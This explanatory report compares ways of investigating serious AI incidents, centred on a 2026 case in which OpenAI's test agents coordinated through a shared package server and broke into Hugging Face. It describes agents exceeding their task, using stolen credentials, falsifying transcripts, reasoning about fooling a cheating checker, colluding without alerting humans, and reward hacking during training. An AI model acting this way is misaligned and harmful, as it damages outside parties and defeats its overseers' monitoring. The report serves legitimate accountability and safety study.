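# Investigating serious AI incidents: short reviews by independent evaluators and government investigation teams

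## What is an incident investigation, and who can carry one out?

An incident investigation is an organised attempt to find out why something went wrong, so that it does not happen again. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry, where one failure can kill many people, have long run such investigations under written rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2023), which licenses and oversees civilian reactors, defines an investigation as "a formal process conducted for the purpose of accident prevention". Investigators gather and analyse information, determine causes, and pass the results to the regulator, the industry and the public. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigations, has a very similar definition that also includes making safety recommendations.

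In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of August, both OpenAI and a small group of outsiders had published reports on the event. A serious AI incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system causes grave harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes its developer's control. The definition includes near misses because investigators can learn much the same lessons from them with less harm done. Aviation law likewise defines a "serious incident" as one in which an accident was highly probable. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses different terms for AI. Under its definitions, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts, an "AI incident" requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly lead to harm is an "AI hazard".

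### Investigation, inspection, audit and enforcement

If a tank at a chemical plant overflows and burns, an investigator tries to find out why, including what the level gauge showed, who was watching it, and why nobody had replaced the gauge. An inspector checks whether the rest of the site is safe now and follows the rules, and could do the same at a plant that has never had a fire.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes an audit as a documented check, based on objective evidence, of whether an organisation's procedures are adequate and whether people follow them. If a plant's manual calls for a monthly gauge test, the auditor checks whether monthly is often enough and whether the tests took place. Investigators can be audited too. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) reviewed how the NRC decides whether to send a team out after an event, and recommended a well-defined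 screening process with worked examples.

The IAEA defines enforcement as a regulator applying sanctions to an operator to correct and, where appropriate, penalise a breach of its licence conditions. Courts do related work when they decide who must pay for the damage or whether anyone committed a crime.

Official labels do not always match these distinctions. The NRC has three levels of response to a significant event and calls the lower two "inspections", although their purpose is to learn about one particular event. Rule-makers are most careful to separate investigation from enforcement. Under European Union law, an air safety investigation may "in no case" apportion blame or liability, and it runs separately from any court case. The NRC likewise bars its highest-level team from assessing specific violations of its rules. The usual reason is that pilots and engineers will say less if they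 expect their answers to be used in court. The drawback is that people who want to know who was to blame must find out another way.

### Root causes and contributing factors

*The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives the example of a worker who slips on oil on a plant floor. If investigators blame only the oil, the remedy is to clean it up and tell the worker to be careful, and the floor stays clean only until the next leak. If they also ask where the oil came from, how long it had been there and whether anyone had reported it, they may find that the plant had no effective programme for inspecting and repairing its equipment. The lack of such a programme is the root cause, an underlying condition whose removal would have prevented the event or made it much less likely.

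A contributing factor has a weaker connection to the event. If the worker also struck a sharp-edged bench on the way down, the bench made the injury worse, but the worker would have fallen anyway. European railway investigators make this distinction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/572* (2020) defines a causal factor as something whose correction would, in all likelihood, have prevented the occurrence. ERA's *Contributing Factor*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, defines a contributing factor as anything that made the event more likely, faster or more severe but whose removal would not have prevented it. Others use the term more loosely. OSHA's *Incident Investigation*, for instance, includes root causes among "all the factors contributing to an incident" that employers should find and correct.

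OSHA's *Conduct Incident Investigations* recommends the "five whys", in which investigators ask why of each successive answer until they reach something that, once corrected, would keep similar problems from happening. Five is only a rule of thumb, so investigators have to judge when to stop. Each further step tends to lead away from frontline workers and towards the people who set the budget. In one OSHA example, an employer investigates several releases of flammable material, none of which ignites, and attributes each to operator error. A later release ignites and kills several workers. Funding cuts had left the instruments faulty, and the operators could not have prevented the accident. The employer had ended each earlier investigation too soon, which is one reason it matters who investigates.

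### The evidence in an AI case

After an AI incident, most of the evidence is text, unlike the wreckage and flight recorders that air accident investigators have. The terms for this evidence need some explanation.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions on a computer, with little human direction. It is usually built around a language model, a program trained to produce text. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, gives it instructions and turns its output into actions with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The scaffolding then returns the result of each action to the model, which produces the output for the next action.

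The transcript is the record of those actions and results. If the developer keeps it, the transcript also includes the agent's chain of thought, which is the written reasoning that the model generates as it works towards its next action. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning set out a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its own code. They also cite a finding that heavy penalties for such reasoning during training can lead models to hide the behaviour. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but it may be incomplete or misleading. It is also sensitive material that developers seldom release, and voluntary public databases of AI incidents usually lack it.

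Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computer systems where an agent can act without, in principle, affecting anything outside. An investigator therefore needs records of the sandbox as well as of the agent, to see what the agent could reach and how. The isolation is not reliable. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside.

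These records show what an agent did, but explaining why is harder. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups: system factors, such as training data and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads a situation or chooses badly. For example, an agent might send a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained planted instructions. Each cause of this incident suggests a different fix. The page is a contextual factor, weak input filtering is a system factor, and the cause closest to the event is a cognitive error, in which the agent treated the planted text as an order.

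Even the developer can fail to identify the system factors that caused an incident. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI's best explanation was a hypothesis that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have done harm in combination.

AI investigators have one advantage over aviation investigators because they can run the model again. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could be still more thorough by removing parts of the training data and observing how the resulting behaviour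 changed. All of this depends on access that only the developer can give, though a law could require it to do so.

### Five kinds of investigator

The company itself is nearly always the first to investigate an incident. It knows its own systems, holds the records and can start within minutes. In some industries, companies are required to investigate. OSHA, for example, requires employers covered by its chemical safety standard to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. But when a company investigates itself, its managers are judging decisions that they or their colleagues made, and they largely control what anyone else learns.

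A company may also allow an external review by consent, in which it and the outsiders agree on access, scope and the right to publish. In AI, the outsiders are typically independent evaluators, organisations that test AI systems or examine their behaviour and have no legal powers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on such a review of the OpenAI incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, and OpenAI did not pay them for the work.

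An investigation board is a permanent public body that finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but does not regulate or punish. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Every European Union member state must provide for one in civil aviation, with its own budget, and the board may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. It must also be independent of the aviation regulators, because a regulator may have certified the faulty part. The EU rules define the "persons involved" in an accident to include regulators' staff, as well as the crew, the airline and the manufacturer.

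Regulators also investigate incidents by sending an inspection team to the site, backed by the regulator's power to order changes or a shutdown. The team can arrive already knowing the plant and the rules, but it may find that its own agency missed something. To limit this problem, the NRC staffs its highest-level teams, as far as possible, with people who have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the facility. It also requires them to consider whether the NRC's own actions were timely and adequate.

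Finally, a government can appoint a commission of inquiry, a temporary body that investigates one disaster, reports and dissolves. President Obama appointed one after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. A commission can draw on eminent people from outside the industry and its regulator, but someone has to find it staff, money and legal authority after the disaster. For the most serious events, the NRC can use a similar body, an independent Accident Review Group, in place of its ordinary team or alongside it.

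### How the investigators differ

These bodies differ in six features: the trigger, compulsory powers, the scope of the questions, the staff and time available, control over publication, and what follows from the findings. The trigger is the rule for which events somebody must investigate, and at what level. Compulsory powers are legal authority to demand documents, testimony, entry to premises or the preservation of evidence. A company that investigates itself decides all six, except where the law intervenes. For a commission of inquiry, they depend on the order or statute that creates it, so they vary from one disaster to the next. The other three kinds are easier to compare, and the table gives one example of each. The twelve-month target in the aviation column comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common rules for air travel.

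| Feature | External review by consent (OpenAI, 2026) | Investigation board (EU civil aviation) | Inspection team (NRC, highest level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agreement with the company | Every accident and serious incident, with exceptions for some small or unmanned aircraft | NRC officials decide, using set criteria and, for power reactors, estimates of risk |
| Compulsory powers | None | Legal authority over the investigation; people involved must report the event without delay | The regulator's powers over the licence, including a say in when the plant restarts |
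| Scope | Seven questions agreed in advance | The board decides | A charter that the NRC's executive director approves |
| Staff and time | Three people, six days on site | Permanent staff; final report within twelve months if possible | Experts chosen for the event; final report within 45 days unless the director allows longer |
| Publication | The reviewers publish; the company may redact most non-public information | The investigating state publishes | The NRC publishes |
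| What follows | Nothing binding | Safety recommendations | Follow-up actions that the NRC assigns to its offices and tracks |

The NRC gives its most senior teams only about six weeks, so a short deadline is not in itself a sign of a weak investigation. The columns differ more sharply on who decides whether to investigate and what investigators may ask, and in the first column the company has a say in both.

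After a serious AI incident, the company could admit a few independent evaluators on terms it negotiates with them, or a government team with compulsory powers, its own staff and more time could investigate. People disagree about whether the government team would discover important things that the evaluators could not, and whether those discoveries would be worth the cost and delay.

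## What did the six-day review of the OpenAI incident find, and what could it not examine?

Wijk and colleagues published their findings on the Hugging Face attack, along with the terms of their review, a timeline of their visits and a long account of what they could not establish. These details make their report a good example of how an external review works in practice when the company consents to it.

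### The incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called ExploitGym. Each task names a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, and it ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted and the sandboxes shared.

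The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the named flaw could not lead to the flag. Agents with impossible tasks tried other ways to get a passing score, and on July 8 one of them created a folder on Artifactory whose name was a request for help. Other agents found it and replied in the same way. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

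The attack took about three days. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent uploaded a dataset built to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. In its technical report, OpenAI counts 41 server processes where agents ran code and four private code repositories they downloaded. A large share of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

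Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20, after an alert about a different attack on OpenAI's systems. The company told the public the next day.

### The terms

OpenAI soon faced calls for more detail. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but given no date for it. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment confined to seven questions:

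- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did agents take steps to conceal what they did?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI added the last question. The other six closely resemble questions in an outline that METR had published the day before, on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The agreement did not include three topics from that outline: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. There was reason to ask about a wider pattern, because METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers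 acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' remit. In practice they examined a shorter period, because they saw only one transcript from before July 7, which they had requested. This may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as July 7 to July 13.

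OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' chain of thought, down from more than a hundred in the private version of the report, so the investigators paraphrased many of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed various quantities and some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

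OpenAI paid no fee but gave the investigators free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

### What each visit added

The original plan was a single visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board with about 150,000 entries. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received the full record of the board, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was and had had very little time with most of it. If the review had ended on schedule, the published report would presumably have been similar to that draft.

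On August 3, the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data, which would have shown whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They said they would continue without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI chose not to provide the broader set, saying it would take substantial extra time to assemble.

The investigators spent much of their second visit, on August 5 and 6, working out what material they had. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They also began tracing messages on the board back to the agents that wrote them, and found a serious gap in the transcripts. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of these in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise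 with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address, and the search had missed most of what happened.

The investigators do not suggest that OpenAI did this on purpose, and they describe its staff as forthcoming. But they could detect the gap only because they had a second source of evidence, the message board, to compare with the first. Reviewers who receive a single set of documents, chosen by the company, cannot make that comparison.

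OpenAI then invited them back for August 15 and 16 and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. The agent had to have run ExploitGym between July 7 and July 13, and its transcript had to mention the board. These brought the total to about 1,300, since some were already in the earlier set. The tracing test now found a likely author for 99 of 100 messages, and the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had also raised the limit on how much text their analysis software could process, from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

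Nearly complete transcripts changed the investigators' account of the incident considerably. After the second visit, they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the transcripts, they could see which agent wrote each message, which agents read it and what they did next, and they pieced together large joint projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. A label they had taken for a phase of one project turned out to be the name of an agent, which had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, though OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

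It is hard to say how much of this came from extra days and how much from extra data, because the investigators got both at once. Both depended on OpenAI's invitation. The six days also exclude a lot of drafting between visits, and the whole process took four weeks from agreement to publication. The investigators still ran short of time. They used AI agents to search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but for three of these, including evasion of security checks, they could not read much of the resulting analysis. They also did not look at the ends of the transcripts to see why so many agents had stopped at the same moment on July 12.

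### What the investigators concluded

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Every agent's instructions allowed only the named flaw as a route to the flag. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond the task, but did it anyway. One noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few agents held back from particular steps on ethical grounds, but this rarely limited what the agents did. For example, one vetoed another's plan to email a data owner, calling it social engineering. The investigators found between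 three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

In the investigators' view, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how a check for cheating worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scoring program would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed at once by submitting the flags.

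This differs from the company's account. When it disclosed the incident in July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were seeking test solutions, and its August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. If the investigators are right, hiding the solutions better might not have stopped the attack, because the agents could already produce the flags.

Both reports contain evidence that the benchmark contributed. The investigators cite the benchmark makers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found in its own test results that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This finding, from records that only OpenAI held, is fairly strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board.

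### Relying on a model that took part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not have read 1,300 of them. The investigators used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. These agents searched the transcripts, picked out passages and wrote summaries, producing well over a thousand pages. The investigators read what seemed most important and checked what they could. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

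The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, their summaries tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland, false description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Wijk told a reporter that the analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

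The investigators also took seriously the possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately deceived them in its analysis. It had worked with other agents on activity that it had recognised in its reasoning as unwanted, and reading about collusion might have made it more inclined to collude. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

This weakens some findings more than others. The finding that agents organised themselves to attack Hugging Face is among the most secure in the report, because the messages survive and the investigators read many of them. Findings that something rarely happened are much less secure. The claim that agents seldom reasoned about evading human detection holds only if the analysis agents overlooked very little in more than a thousand long transcripts, and the investigators say their searches could have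 missed stronger examples. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators they had the same impression, but at that point the company had not finished its own scans for severe deception either.

The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They did not have time to read so much by hand.

### What the review left to OpenAI

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, August 26. It is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the investigators' report, but it covers the whole two months and several subjects outside the seven questions.

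| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Message boards and internet access during training, May | Out of scope | Dated account |
| First takeover of Artifactory, from June 26 | One transcript, otherwise OpenAI's word | Dated account, with the alerts and the response |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 8–13 | Detailed account of reasoning and collaboration | Detailed account of the technical steps |
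| Attack on OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | Out of scope | Short account |
| Origins of the behaviour in training | Out of scope | Examples, and trends from training |
| Safeguards and remedies | Out of scope | Lessons and a plan in four areas |

The subjects excluded from the review turned out to be important. In May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By May 26 agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an internal OpenAI team saw both the agents' message board on Artifactory and some of the forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' traffic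 took Artifactory offline, and OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The company switched to a fresh copy, added restrictions and resumed testing on July 7, but a new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reasonably concluded from this history that OpenAI had missed several chances to act.

The June 27 alert fell within the period the outside review covered, but the investigators had agreed not to examine the effectiveness of safeguards. An accident investigator would ask what the on-call staff knew, whom they consulted and why they let the run continue. Only OpenAI has publicly examined that decision. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

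The likeliest root causes of the incident in any of the published material lie in training, and no outsider has tested them. OpenAI describes one agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed off-limits systems at an increasing rate as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that this grew out of training in which models had an approved tool for working together. A researcher had mentioned such training to the investigators, but they could not pursue it.

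The investigators also could not run the main model to test its behaviour. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a model that has just broken into another company, but a future agreement could perhaps provide for a secure copy for outsiders to run.

The July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems involved another internal model. Its agents found keys and code that the earlier activity had left on Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Separately that day, agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's computers and may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. The investigators saw no transcripts from this attack.

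OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings, and says CrowdStrike was among the experts it retained to assist its lawyers. This provides some check on the technical account, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication and had no remit to confirm its contents.

### Was it independent?

Critics object mainly to OpenAI's control over the arrangements. The Indian Express wrote that the company had dictated the terms, limited the review to the week of the attack and let the researchers in for only a few days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which is mainly about later assessments, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what outsiders examine. It also cites the heavy use of AI agents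 as a reason to consider the August review incomplete.

Wijk and colleagues call the review an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in while it was still investigating, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions at a very busy time. When they pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI did the work to fill the gap, although it could have published the weaker report.

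There is little sign that OpenAI distorted the answers to the seven questions. The published report embarrasses the company in many places and contradicts it on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI also supplied the data that made the August version much more detailed than the first draft, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to control the findings. But the critics are right about the choice of questions. OpenAI's agreement limited outsiders to studying what the agents did, so they did not study the company's own actions, where many of the chances to prevent the attack were missed.

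A footnote in the report may be better evidence for the critics than the length of the visits. In it, the investigators write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But any reviewer who needs an invitation, however honest, has to think about future invitations, and readers cannot tell which sentences were softened as a result.

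The review has already had some effect as a precedent. By October METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, whose models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research organisations to assess its models and safeguards more generally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

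The terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, are better than the August terms in some ways. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. However, Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's new assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

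## What do advocates of a government team ask for, and what are the alternatives?

On July 30, 2026, the day after OpenAI agreed to the outside review, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation of the attack. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the effort, and twelve others signed. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that the coalition wanted investigators, supported by independent auditors, to find out how the breach happened, judge whether safeguards and reporting arrangements had been adequate, and work out how to prevent another. It also wanted the White House to use the findings to create a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI. The request was broader than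 the review OpenAI had accepted, which did not cover whether safeguards were adequate.

On the same day, one of the signatories, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, called on Congress to hold immediate hearings and obtain all the incident reports and technical findings (Branch, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*). Lawmakers would then consider new legal requirements, such as mandatory incident reporting and pre-release checks on exceptionally capable models. Branch particularly wanted to know what happened after Hugging Face shut the agents out and before OpenAI discovered what they had been doing.

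Congress responded, mostly by letter. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and gave OpenAI until October 1 to hand over documents, according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal sent his own questions, and TechSpot reports that one was about the restrictions on the independent investigators.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, made the most specific proposal for a new body. They published it in The Guardian on September 8, in an article that Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has the staff and money to examine AI systems, and can bring in outside experts such as METR. Their model is the NTSB, which can issue subpoenas, speak to employees and hire experts. Aircraft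 operators must also preserve wreckage and records for it.

Arnold and Llerena also propose some protections for AI companies. The body would open an investigation only when an event met clear criteria, and would investigate only that event. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company would not face several investigations of the same facts.

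The last point has become more relevant since they wrote. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (which enforces consumer protection and competition law), a coalition of state attorneys general and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were looking into the incident, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Yet Arnold and Llerena thought no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

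The table compares the three proposals, using the coalition's announcement, Branch's article and the passages that Common Dreams quotes.

| | Coalition letter | Public Citizen | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The administration, with independent auditors | Congress | A federal body modelled on the NTSB, with outside experts |
| Trigger | This incident | This incident | "Clear triggers", not defined |
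| Powers | Not stated | Hearings; obtaining reports and findings | Compelling documents and testimony |
| Size | Not stated | Not stated | Enough staff to examine the systems; no number |
| Confidentiality | Not stated | Not stated | Protection in law for certain information |
| Publication | Not stated | Not stated, beyond the hearings | The public learns what happened |

None of the three gives a number of investigators, and nobody prominent seems to have asked for a large government inspection team of any stated size. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three August reviewers, came closest. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, host Dwarkesh Patel called it "sort of insane" that three people had done such an important investigation in six days. Cotra replied that she would love to investigate such incidents "with much more depth and many more people". But she was inviting listeners to apply for jobs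 at METR and Redwood Research, and did not ask for a government team.

### A board or a regulator's inspectors?

Arnold and Llerena are asking for an investigation board. Their proposal would not give it the power to order a company to change its training or shut down a model. The coalition's investigation would be more like a commission of inquiry because it would cover a single event, though an existing agency could also carry it out.

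Nobody in this group explicitly asks for inspectors like the NRC's. Branch comes closest, calling for clearly defined government authority to intervene when AI systems pose significant public risks. A regulator with that authority would probably need inspectors. If they had learned in June that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, they could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, which a board could not have done.

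Inspectors would require a much larger change in the law than a board would. Congress could create a board with a statute that covers only investigations, but inspectors need the backing of a regulator, and the regulator needs rules to enforce. Someone who thinks the United States should not regulate AI development could still support a board.

Either body could also ask the wrong questions. Nguyen and colleagues object to describing the incident as the work of "rogue" or "misaligned" agents, because this draws attention away from the people who designed the tests and decided to run them. They warn that investigations focused on the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". The August review mainly studied the agents' behaviour, so it is open to this criticism, but a government team with the same focus would be too.

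### What a full investigation would involve

METR's July outline describes a much fuller investigation than the August review. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and select the most serious for deeper study. Independent researchers would ideally lead these studies, or at least review them in depth. METR addresses the proposal to companies, and it does not depend on a government body.

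Many of the outline's questions are about what the agents did, and OpenAI accepted most of these for the August review. Another question in the outline is which safeguards were active at the time.

The remaining questions are about causes. Investigators would ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for success, encouraged the behaviour. They would also ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove its cause.

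Transcripts alone cannot answer most questions about causes, which is why METR asks for so much access. For example, investigators may want to know whether agents attacked Hugging Face because they were working on a hacking test or because many of their tasks were impossible. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the evidence points more clearly to the impossible tasks. In a different OpenAI case, an agent that lacked a tool it needed for a biology task also broke out of its sandbox and cheated. But to settle the question, investigators would have to rerun the model on other kinds of impossible tasks, and OpenAI had locked the main model away.

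The next step is to search the training data. METR suggests running a language model over the training records with written instructions for recognising a behaviour. For example, investigators could count how often agents escaped a sandbox during training and how often they received a reward afterwards.

A strong correlation would still not prove that the rewards caused the attack. Investigators would need to run the ablation experiments METR proposed, which involve retraining the model without parts of the data. If a model trained without the suspect tasks no longer breaks out, the tasks were probably a cause; otherwise, investigators have to look for other causes. Retraining a very large model could be expensive, so they might have to repeat only part of the training or use a smaller model.

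METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The August review was one of these narrower investigations, so criticising it for not completing METR's whole programme would be unfair. However, OpenAI's own account is not a substitute for the rest of that programme.

### The records investigators need

Some evidence will exist only if the company decided to keep it before anything went wrong. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers, and the businesses that deploy agents, keep three kinds of information and give them to investigators on request: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

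Each helps to expose a different kind of cause. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that usually bases its advice on a customer's past orders but sometimes gives only generic advice. It does this when a limit on how often it can query the order database stops it from seeing the orders. The database's records would show this, but a log of the conversation alone might make the agent look careless. A programming agent might likewise fail to fix a bug because its scaffolding, the code around the model, did not show it all the error messages. An investigator who saw only the agent's output would wrongly blame the model.

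Information about tools would also help when agents tamper with the transcripts. In the OpenAI incident, Cotra explained, some agents found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. The reviewers noticed because the agents had not altered their written reasoning. An agent would write that it was about to fake a command, the transcript would show a command and output that made no sense, and the agent would then write that the trick had worked. A future agent might not disclose the trick in its reasoning, but investigators could still check the transcript against a separate record of what the tool had received.

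These three kinds of information are mostly about the agent and its surroundings. Ezell and colleagues draw partly on a system for classifying the causes of aviation accidents, which covers the crew's actions, unsafe supervision and organisational influences such as a company's procedures. To study supervision and organisational influences at an AI company, investigators would also need staff messages, records of who approved a test and notes from the people on call. They could not address Nguyen and colleagues' concern about management without this material.

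### The argument for a government team

The advocates do not all make the same argument, but the case for a government team can be put in four premises:

1. When investigators need a company's consent, the company can limit what they ask.
2. Short visits miss the causes of an incident.
3. A company that sets the terms can control what investigators publish.
4. A government team would do better on scope, time and publication.

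The August review strongly supports the first premise. A company might consent to a broad investigation if it thought the results would reassure its customers, but it has most reason to refuse when the answers are likely to be embarrassing, and those are the cases in which outsiders most need to know.

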